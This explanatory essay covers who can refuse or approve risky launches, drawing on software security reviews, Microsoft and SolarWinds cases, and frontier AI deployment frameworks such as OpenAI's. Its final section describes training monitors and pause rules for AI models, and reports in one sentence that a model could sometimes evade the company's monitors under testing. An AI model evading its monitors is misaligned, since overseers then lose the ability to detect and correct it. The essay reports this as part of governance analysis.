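Suppose that on Wednesday 6 January, five days before the document-sharing launch, security reviewer Neil Farrow tests the compensating control by opening one file every ten minutes, and no alert goes off. He now puts the weekly chance of an attack at 0.4%, which raises the expected cost of shipping to $1.05 million. Waiting would cost $0.9 million, so he wants to hold the launch. Abbott still puts the chance at 0.2%, because the company knows all of the first 200 customers, and she wants to launch on Monday.

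If security has a veto, Farrow withholds his approval and the launch stops. He and Abbott write their report on Thursday morning and find they disagree about only one number. Vice-president Colin Marsh and the company's head of security read it that afternoon and ask why the alert counts the addresses an account tries in a minute rather than in a day. Engineers can change that by Friday, so the executives approve the launch on condition that the alert goes off when Farrow repeats his slow test.

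If the business signs, Farrow advises Abbott not to launch. She reads his advice on Thursday, disagrees, signs on Friday and launches on Monday. She might be right about the 0.2%. But even if he convinced her that the figure was 0.4%, she might still sign, because the company's share of the expected cost would be $0.34 million, well below the cost of waiting.

Abbott could have thought of the better alert herself. She has to look for a compromise if someone can veto the launch, but if it needs only her signature, she can launch without a compromise.

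### Designing an escalation route

Both the security reviewer and the product team should be able to escalate a dispute. The reviewer shouldn't need a manager's permission, since the manager may have more to lose from annoying the business. To limit frivolous escalations, the company can require a one-page statement of the flaw, the possible harm and what would change the reviewer's mind.

The launch should wait while the escalation is open. Otherwise, customers may be using the service before the executives have read Farrow's argument. Waiting gives a stubborn reviewer considerable power, because each working day of delay costs $30,000. The company therefore needs a short time limit, perhaps two working days for an imminent launch.

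If the launch goes ahead automatically when the time to decide runs out, an executive who would rather not take responsibility can just leave the report unread. If the dispute instead moves up a level and the launch stays on hold, the delay costs 30,000 a day, which gives the product team a reason to chase an answer.

Many companies will want the approver's rank to rise with severity, as it does in Microsoft's current guidance. The possible loss is probably a better measure than the expected loss. If the control works as planned, the document-sharing exception has an expected loss of $0.48 million, which a manager with a $1 million spending limit could approve. But the company could lose $40 million, and its customers could lose even more. Only someone with the authority to commit $40 million should be able to accept that risk.

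The company should record dissent. Under NIST's framework, assessors who recheck a system after repairs add new results without changing the original ones. A weakness that the authorising official accepts stays in the assessment report, so a later reader can see what the official knew.

Some forms make it hard to object. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance programmes, has a draft template for releasing its code to the public, *Risk Acceptance and Exemption Criteria of Open Sourcing*. If a project doesn't meet every item on a checklist, code reviewers and a security officer enter recommendations, and the business owner signs the risk acceptance. The form's only options for a recommendation are "Approved" and "Needs Approval", so a reviewer who thinks the code should stay private has no option for saying so.

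A dissent is most useful if it includes a prediction that someone can check soon. Attacks are too rare to show whether Farrow was right about the 0.4%. But if he also writes that the repair will miss its 22 February date, the company will know within weeks whether he was right about that, and can weigh his next objection accordingly.

### How escalation goes wrong

A team that expects a refusal may look for a friendlier approver. This allegedly happened at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) in 2025. Officials associated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting initiative, wanted to copy the agency's Numident database to a cloud environment. The database holds the details people give when applying for a Social Security card, including their parents' names and Social Security numbers, according to Government Accountability Project's *Protected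 Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). Borges was the agency's chief data officer.

According to an internal risk assessment reported by NPR (2025), the agency's career security staff warned that unauthorised access would have a catastrophic impact and recommended against using the real data. FedScoop, citing the complaint, reported that officials approved access to the cloud environment but wanted more discussion before anyone copied the database there. The request then went to Michael Russo, a DOGE-affiliated official who had briefly been the agency's chief information officer, and he approved it. Whistleblower Network News reports a stronger allegation, that the security office refused and the requesters went to Russo to get around it.

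These accounts differ on whether Russo overruled a refusal by the security office or made the first decision after the office had only asked for more discussion. A company can avoid this ambiguity by naming one approver for each kind of risk and recording every refusal. Anyone who asks a second person for approval should have to attach the first person's answer.

The data appears to have moved in late June. In July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, authorised its use, writing that the business need was "higher than the security risk" and that "I accept all risks". That made him the named risk owner, but apparently only after the copy existed, and he didn't specify which risks he was accepting. The loss would also fall mainly on other people, since according to the disclosure the government might have to give every American a new Social Security number. The agency told NPR that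 the copy had stayed inside its secure environment, overseen by its information security team.

Treating silence as consent is less dramatic and probably more common. Abbott could email Farrow on Friday afternoon that the service will launch on Monday unless he objects, when Farrow might already have gone home. According to BSIMM's description of an enforced gate, passing software automatically or granting exceptions without due consideration defeats the purpose of the check. GitLab requires an entry in every approval section of a request, so a missing answer is at least visible. The gate's software should also treat an empty section as a refusal.

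Sometimes escalation starts so late, or lasts so long, that approval is the only practical option. ProPublica investigated how the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for US agencies, handled GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. In 2020 the reviewers asked for diagrams showing how the product encrypted data as it moved between servers. When Microsoft said this was too difficult, the reviewers suggested starting with the email service alone, but they never got the detail they wanted for that either.

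FedRAMP didn't reject the application, and agencies could use the product during the review. By late 2024 the product had spread across the government, and the reviewers concluded that they had little choice but to authorise it, with a warning to agencies. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout, and the official who dealt with FedRAMP blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams.

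A refusal in 2020 would have been awkward because the Justice Department had already adopted the product. By 2024, a refusal would have affected many agencies. Microsoft also had little reason to hurry, since its customers could use the product during the review and FedRAMP's public website listed it as under review, which was good publicity. A company can prevent these problems by keeping a product from users until the review ends and by setting a date after which missing evidence counts as a failure.

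Reviewers may also keep their objections out of the official record. Microsoft hired two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, to assess GCC High. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both said privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. FedRAMP encouraged such private feedback because the company under assessment pays the assessors. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment. Assessors may privately raise concerns that they would otherwise withhold, but anyone who reads only the official report will miss them.

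A reviewer who almost always loses escalations may stop objecting. If an escalation takes two days of work and executives side with security one time in twenty, the reviewer spends an average of 40 working days for each launch decision changed. Escalations then fall, and executives may conclude that the products are getting safer.

A company can check whether reviewers have given up on escalating by comparing escalations with findings over the bug bar. If reviewers still find about fifty a year and teams ship as many of them unfixed as before, but escalations have dropped from twelve to two, the reviewers have probably given up. Executives can make this less likely by explaining in writing why they overruled a reviewer. A reviewer who learns that the delay would have cost ten times the expected loss may accept the decision and still object the next time.

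## What makes a refusal hold against commercial pressure

Neil Farrow can withhold his approval only if the company's procedure allows it. Whether he does so, and whether his refusal stands after a vice-president calls, depends on things the procedure doesn't cover, such as how long he had to examine the product and what his colleagues lose if it launches late.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its economic model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. But a superior who knows little about the options does better to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because an alternative picked blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

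At a launch gate with a security veto, the reviewer is in the superior's position and the product team in the subordinate's. Let E be the chance that the reviewer learns enough to judge a launch, e the chance that the team has worked out a plan, and α the chance that the team's favourite plan is also the one the reviewer would choose. In the simplest version of the model, the reviewer gets the outcome he wants with probability

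E + (1 − E) × e × α

Suppose Farrow has the final say on 50 launches a year but has time to examine only 10, so E is 0.2. The teams always have a plan, and α is 0.7. Farrow gets the outcome he wants in 76% of launches. He changes 3 of the 10 he examines, and 12 of the other 40 go out in a form he would have rejected if he had looked. More formal authority wouldn't help, since he already has the final say on every launch. Adding a second reviewer with the same amount of time would raise the number of launches changed from 3 to 6 and cut the number missed from 12 to 9.

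Deadlines also reduce scrutiny. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who loses money by waiting investigates less if the product will soon be obsolete, and approves without looking if he trusts the subordinate enough. They add, without working it out formally, that a subordinate with a bad proposal might gain by submitting it late. A reviewer who receives a launch request two days before the launch date should therefore examine it more closely than usual, though reviewers tend to examine late requests less closely.

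But even an uninformed reviewer has some power. The rubber-stamping result assumes that even a proposal the superior wouldn't have chosen is better than doing nothing. If one of the options would cause a loss, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules that option out. This works only with hard information, the economists' term for evidence the other side can verify. Farrow can repeat a test of the file permissions in a few minutes, but he can't verify an assurance that the team takes security seriously.

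The model also contains an argument against strong vetoes. Subordinates who expect a superior to overrule them put less effort into finding good proposals, so a product team might leave all the security thinking to the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as a wrong action and more checking makes people behave better. A published bug bar turns much of a security review into monitoring. The argument against vetoes is stronger for design questions, where nobody has a list of right answers.

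Aghion and Tirole support the theory with examples rather than measurements. They suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates, corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking at whom people try to win over. In a software company, that might be whoever product managers visit before they announce a launch date.

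### The warnings about Microsoft's sign-in software

ProPublica reported in 2024 on Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer who had plenty of information but no authority over the product. His team responded to attacks on Microsoft's most sensitive customers. After a puzzling break-in at a technology company in 2016, he found a flaw in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which lets employees sign in once to use nearly all their work programs. An attacker who broke into a server on a customer's premises could steal a private key and use it to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. The attacker could then enter the customer's cloud accounts as anyone, and the sign-ins would look ordinary in the logs.

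Two groups at Microsoft turned Harris down. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported vulnerabilities the company needs to address, declined because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's own server. Its staff considered that server the "security boundary", a term that had no formal definition at the time, according to former employees.

Harris then asked the product team to tell customers to switch off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. According to Harris, product manager Mark Morowczynski objected that a public warning would alert attackers. Switching it off would also prevent federal employees from reaching the cloud with the smart cards that government rules required, and could hurt Microsoft's chances at a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. The feature was also a selling point against Okta, a rival whose users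 had to sign in twice. Harris recalled being told that this "was a business decision, not a technical one".

Harris kept trying as the evidence grew. In 2017 the security company CyberArk published the attack method, and in 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that a forged token would also get past multifactor authentication, such as a code sent by text message. Harris took this to managers including Bharat Shah, a corporate vice-president who oversaw the response centre and security for Microsoft's Azure cloud business. They sent him back to the response centre. On his own initiative, he persuaded the New York Police Department to switch off the feature.

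Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used the flaw to steal data from several federal agencies. The attack led Microsoft to advise customers to switch off the feature, which it had not done when Harris proposed it three years earlier.

Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". Some evidence supports this. When CyberArk described the flaw to about ten researchers in a private chat, most saw little to worry about. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified. Harris now works for a competitor, and much of what he says about the meetings rests on his memory, although three former colleagues recalled him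 complaining about the decision at the time. The smart-card problem was also a real drawback for customers.

But the industry consensus is a better defence of the response centre than of the product team. If the team refused partly to protect a contract, better technical evidence was unlikely to change its mind. The response centre had formal authority over reported flaws but lacked the staff to use it. Former employees told ProPublica that it received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and one said staff learned to look for a way to reach a "won't fix" decision. Product managers earned their pay and promotions by releasing new features.

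Harris was also objecting to a product that millions of people already used. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later only at a high cost. The superior then steps in only if continuing would lose more than stopping would cost. A launch gate lets the reviewer object before that cost exists.

### The postponement of Windows Recall

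In June 2024, Microsoft gave way to outside critics within two weeks. On 20 May it had announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves an image of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen before. Recall was due for release on 18 June with a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs.

In *1st June 2024*, Willison (2024) drew attention to a test by Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher. Recall kept the text from its images in a database on the computer, so an attacker who stole that one file could get a record of nearly everything the user had typed or viewed. Beaumont tried this with widely available data-stealing software. Microsoft's security product detected the software, but its automatic response came too late.

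On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless users chose to turn it on. Users would have to prove they were present, for example with their face or fingerprint, before viewing their history, and Recall would decrypt the images only then. On 13 June the company postponed the general release and said Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows, "in the coming weeks" (Microsoft, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024). GeekWire later reported that the date had moved to October. Insiders received Recall on 22 November (Microsoft, *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*, 2024), about five months after the original launch date.

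Pavan Davuluri, the corporate vice-president for Windows and devices, signed the announcement, but Microsoft hasn't said who made the decision. The company attributed the changes to feedback without naming Beaumont or any other critic, and it didn't mention any objection from its own reviewers. Any such objection evidently hadn't prevented the original announcement. If there was none, a researcher with ordinary tools had found in under two weeks what the company's review had missed or accepted.

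Several things probably made it easier to postpone Recall than to act on Harris's warning. Beaumont's evidence was public, and anyone with the right computer could repeat the test. Microsoft could sell the new computers without Recall and add it later, so it didn't have to delay the whole launch. The timing was also awkward, because on the day of the postponement Smith was testifying to a congressional committee about Microsoft's security failures. In written testimony submitted two days earlier, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) had cited the first round of changes to Recall as an example of the company's new attention to security. It would have been hard to release Recall as planned the following Tuesday.

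Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which of these mattered most. But Beaumont apparently had more influence on the launch than many reviewers with a veto, even though he had no formal authority. An internal reviewer can't rely on a congressional hearing, but can give the same kind of demonstration. Executives are more likely to stop a launch after watching someone steal a file than after reading a severity rating.

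Outside criticism has had less effect since Recall's release. In 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that waits until the user has unlocked Recall and then extracts the decrypted content. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* quotes him as writing that "the vault door is titanium" but "the wall next to it is drywall". Windows Central reports that he told Microsoft on 6 March and that on 3 April the company classified the issue as "not a vulnerability". The attack requires access to the computer as the logged-in user, and Microsoft considers it within Recall's documented design.

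That resembles the answer Harris got, since both depend on the attacker already being inside. The argument is stronger here, because malicious software running as the user can already do a lot of damage. Still, without Recall it could steal much less of the user's past activity. A company that uses a boundary to decide which flaws count should write it down before anyone reports a flaw, for the same reason it sets a bug bar in advance.

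### Priorities and pay

The hearing at which Smith testified followed an investigation by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021.

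Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It hadn't finished a system to replace them automatically, and nothing alerted anyone to old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. In effect, Microsoft had made an open-ended exception to its own practice. The decision to stop is easy to understand, because an outage harms customers immediately and everyone knows who caused it, while an old key may do no visible harm for years.

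The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's culture had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It reached this view after a serious failure, when bad decisions are easiest to see, and it acknowledged that any one of those decisions might be understandable. But it compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers and found they had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider giving new features lower priority than security work until security had substantially improved, and that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable for a public plan with dates.

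In 2002, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. According to ProPublica, product teams became more responsive to the company's security response centre at first, but the centre's influence faded. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's principle. In May 2024 the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "do security" when they faced a choice between security and another priority. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* listed security, quality and AI innovation as its priorities and described the first two as "non-negotiable".

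A memo like Nadella's can help a reviewer, who can quote it in a meeting. But it doesn't change what happens to a manager who ignores it, so Microsoft also changed how it pays its executives. According to Smith's letter to the committee, quoted by GeekWire, a third of the "individual performance element" of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on the leader's cybersecurity work from July 2024. The board's compensation committee assesses that work. Government Technology reports that the rule covers 16 people.

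The sums are small compared with the executives' total pay. Microsoft's *Fiscal Year 2025 Compensation Tables* list Nadella's total as $96.5 million, including $84.2 million in stock awards and a $9.6 million cash bonus. A third of that bonus is about $3.2 million, or 3.3% of his pay, and the rule covers less than that because it applies only to the individual part of the bonus. His stock gains value when the share price rises for any reason.

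An annual bonus is also badly suited to flaws like the one Harris found, which he first raised about three years before the public learned of the attack. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that Microsoft should be able to take back the security part of a bonus if problems come to light later.

The rule also doesn't cover the people who make most launch decisions. According to Government Technology, Smith said that Microsoft wouldn't tie the average employee's pay to security, although managers would discuss security in reviews twice a year. A former member of the response centre had told ProPublica that people in the Azure business got promoted for releasing something new, not for fixing security bugs. Discussing security in reviews may not be enough to change that incentive.

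Extending the same kind of bonus to product managers might not help. Suppose Ruth Abbott earns $40,000 for launching the document-sharing service on time and loses a $20,000 security bonus if someone attacks it before the fix. If the chance of an attack is 1.2%, launching on time costs her an expected $240. The penalty would have to be about $3.3 million to cancel the reward for launching, and no company could collect that from her.

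It's more practical to remove the reward for ignoring the gate. The company could pay Abbott the full $40,000 if she submitted the service for review on time and the gate held it anyway. It could also base her security bonus on things it can check within the year, such as whether her teams fix blockers by the agreed dates and their compensating controls pass independent tests. She would still want to launch, because she believes in the product and has promised it to customers, but a refusal from Farrow would no longer cost her a month's pay or more.

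### Independence and standing

When the committee asked Smith about ProPublica's article, he pointed to Microsoft's new deputy chief information security officers, who oversee security in individual engineering groups. Smith said their job was to monitor constantly, pick up feedback and apply "a principled approach to things", GeekWire reported.

An officer inside a product group learns about a launch much earlier than a reviewer in another building, which raises E in Aghion and Tirole's terms. But if the head of the product group also sets the officer's pay, the officer may soon want the same things as the team. Harris thought Microsoft lacked anyone independent he could turn to. "There is no inspector general-type thing," he told ProPublica.

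Some of the best evidence on standing comes from banks, where a chief risk officer can object to loans and trades much as a security reviewer can object to launches. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at just over seventy large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive, if the officer was among the bank's five highest-paid people, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The index also covered how experienced the directors on the board's risk committee were and how often they met.

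Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better performance and lower tail risk during it, with tail risk measured by how far their shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year. If strong risk officers only blocked profitable business, returns would probably be lower.

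The study doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans for other reasons. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that a bank's results explain its score, but it doesn't rule out a lasting difference in culture. The index also measures the officer's position rather than the number of deals the officer stopped. And a software company has less reason than a bank to accept a refusal, because a bank bears much of the loss on a bad loan, while customers bear three quarters of the loss in the document-sharing example.

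Even so, the index is a useful list of things to check. A company can compare the pay of its head of security with that of the executives whose launches the security team reviews. If the head of security earns a third as much and reports to one of those executives, the others will conclude that the security team's objections matter less than theirs. The company should also make sure that nobody responsible for a launch can decide the reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal. At Microsoft, the same vice-president oversaw both security for the Azure business and the response centre. This left Harris with fewer people to ask, though ProPublica doesn't show that it affected the decision about the flaw he found.

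### A legal bar on known flaws

A reviewer's position is much stronger if nobody in the company has the right to accept the risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will remove that right for many products by requiring manufacturers to supply them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating conditions.

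The Act came into force in December 2024, but this requirement applies only from 11 December 2027. Until then, manufacturers' main obligation under the Act is to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, a duty that began in September 2026. A product on the market before the 2027 date has to meet the new requirement only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards.

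The document-sharing service, which launches on 11 January 2027, is therefore eleven months too early. It might also be outside the Act altogether, since the Act covers online processing only as part of a product, such as an app that wouldn't work without it. A service that people use entirely through a web browser may not qualify.

For a product that does qualify, Colin Marsh can now accept the risk that one customer reads another's files. From December 2027, accepting it would mean approving a breach of the law, which he has no authority to do. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €50 million. Even a 2% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €1 million, roughly the cost of the six-week delay in the example. The company would also bear the whole fine, whereas it bears only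 part of the loss from an attack.

Abbott could still argue that the alert and the short list of invited customers make the flaw impossible to exploit in practice, because manufacturers apply the requirement based on their own risk assessment. Farrow's slow test would then matter even more, since an attacker who can open 144 files a day is clearly exploiting the flaw. The requirement also has no severity threshold, whereas Microsoft's 2010 example let companies ship with known Moderate and Low flaws. If regulators interpret "exploitable" broadly, teams will face so many blockers that they'll be tempted to label most of them unexploitable.

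The word "known" could also give companies a reason not to look for vulnerabilities. The Act requires regular security tests to prevent this, but a company can meet that duty with weak tests. It will probably take a few enforcement cases to establish how much testing is enough.

### Whether it is safe to write things down

A refusal is more likely to hold if the reviewer puts the reasons in writing, because executives find it harder to overrule a clear warning that someone may read later. Regulators and lawyers for angry customers may be among those readers, so the company has reasons both to keep honest records and to avoid them.

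The best-known test of this was *SEC v. SolarWinds*. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, the company whose software updates the Russian hackers had used, along with its head of information security, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that they had misled investors by overstating the company's security and understating the risks it knew about. Much of the evidence came from the company's own files, including a September 2020 document stating that the number of security issues found in the previous month had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams" to resolve them.

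Companies need people to write sentences like that one. An executive who reads it learns that the launch schedule is unrealistic, and it would fit easily in the "Reason" field of an exception record. In the lawsuit, it became evidence against the company and against a man who had received it from colleagues.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case, including claims about SolarWinds' risk warnings to investors, its statements after the attack and its internal accounting controls. He allowed fraud claims to continue over a security statement on the company's website. The statement described password and access controls that the SEC said SolarWinds knew were poor. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case and said this didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether SolarWinds or Brown had committed fraud.

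Security officers and industry groups who supported SolarWinds in court argued that such cases discourage candour. If a regulator can quote an engineer's warning in a fraud complaint, engineers will give fewer warnings, or give them only by phone. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates share less information with a superior whose interests differ from theirs and who might use it to overrule them, and engineers have more to fear from a regulator that can sue than from a manager.

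Microsoft's dealings with the Cyber Safety Review Board show how legal caution can affect what a company discloses. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the signing key. It soon found that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but left it uncorrected for six months. When the Board asked about its plans, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations about an update would reveal privileged communications with its lawyers. Meanwhile, customers were judging their own risks using an explanation that Microsoft no longer believed. Smith later told Congress that Microsoft had updated the post four times and should have done so at least once more.

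Defenders of the SEC's approach can point out that the surviving claims were about SolarWinds's public statements. The internal records mattered because they contradicted the website. On this view, a company that describes its security accurately has little to fear from recording its risks honestly, and without such cases it would have less reason to be accurate. Keeping fewer records isn't safe either. First American paid its penalty after senior managers made public statements without knowing about a flaw that the company's own security staff had identified months earlier. A written warning can also protect its author, who can later use it to prove they raised the problem.

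Both arguments have some force, but the first is stronger for individuals. An engineer who writes an honest warning usually has no control over the company's website, and Brown spent two years as a defendant before the SEC dropped the case. Nobody can easily measure how much the case reduced candour, because there is no record of the warnings people decided not to write. A company could get some indication by comparing written objections with blockers, as it would for escalations.

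It can also make candour less risky. Reviewers can write checkable facts, such as that the team has 42 open findings over the bug bar and fixes about 15 a month, instead of writing that the team is overwhelmed. An executive will find this just as alarming, because at that rate the backlog would take almost three months to clear, and it's harder for a lawyer to quote out of context. The company should also have someone compare its public security claims with the exception register every quarter. If the website promises that only authorised users can open a file, and the register contains an exception for a service where any customer can, the company should correct the website or hold the launch.

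## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is deployed

At most frontier AI developers, the chief executive or a few senior managers make the final decision on whether to launch a model. Other staff test the model and advise them, and at some companies the board can intervene. Each company's safety framework contains the rules and sets capability thresholds in advance. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves, but California and the EU now attach legal duties to them.

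METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compared AI developers' frontier safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that they typically include conditions for halting development, plans for internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. The policies differ in who has to agree before a launch.

### How OpenAI assesses a model

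OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) only to risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the laboratory engineering without human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards against a High capability before deployment. For a Critical capability, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

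The assessment begins with automated tests. Before each test, OpenAI chooses a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. Staff then put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company.

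The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that more evidence is needed, such as tests by outside experts. The group considers the scores, but they don't determine its decision.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest alternatives, such as releasing the model to fewer people. Its recommendations are supposed to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

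The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't set a numerical threshold for this, so two members of the group could agree on every result in both reports and still disagree about whether the model is ready.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) can approve or reject. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. It can even decide without the group's participation, since the framework specifies that the group can't "filibuster".

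OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who objects to a launch may therefore need the chief executive's support to be reappointed. But OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, so a chief executive who rejects the group's advice can't easily hide that from the staff.

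People outside the company see less information. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the group's recommendation, and it can redact or summarise the results. It does publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to.

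The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Accounts of the committee's power vary. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes it as having "final authority" over releases, while the framework gives leadership "all final decisions", subject to reversal by the board. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025, announced terms that October under which the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

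Leadership can launch a model without the committee's approval, but the committee can stop the launch. The framework sets no minimum time between leadership's decision and the release, so the committee can use this power only if it hears about a dispute early enough.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter chairs it, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

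### The August 2026 changes

OpenAI published the current version of its framework in April 2025, when it had no model at the Critical level. The framework calls for a halt to further development of any such model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and the appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level.

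On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

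OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as "rewriting the whole thing", which is stronger than anything in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI then approved Astra under the existing framework. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices for training.

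OpenAI therefore released the first Critical model under a framework with no published standard for Critical safeguards. The safeguards it described in its announcements were extensive, but it decided what was sufficient while preparing the launch, which setting thresholds in advance is meant to avoid.

Some of the new practices let people well below the chief executive stop work. If a monitor detects that a model in training has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended and can block it from internal use.

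### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, at the end of July. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

The two sides agree on most of the facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that separate research leaders now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. Engadget understands that the only change was his departure from the post. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

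It is more useful to ask who now looks at all of a model's risks together than whether a team still exists when its leaders work in separate areas, which is partly a matter of definition. The Next Web argued that no single team looked at them all, but noted that specialists who sit near the engineers may see problems sooner. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could each review all the risks.

The change broke no rule, because OpenAI's framework doesn't list the Preparedness team as a decision-maker or specify who must write the two reports. But the Safety Advisory Group relies on those reports, so whoever writes them has a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A reorganisation can move that authority without a change to the framework.

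### What happens if a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that lowering the safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
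- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 60%, most attackers will use the rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent few attacks but still inconvenience honest users, such as security researchers.

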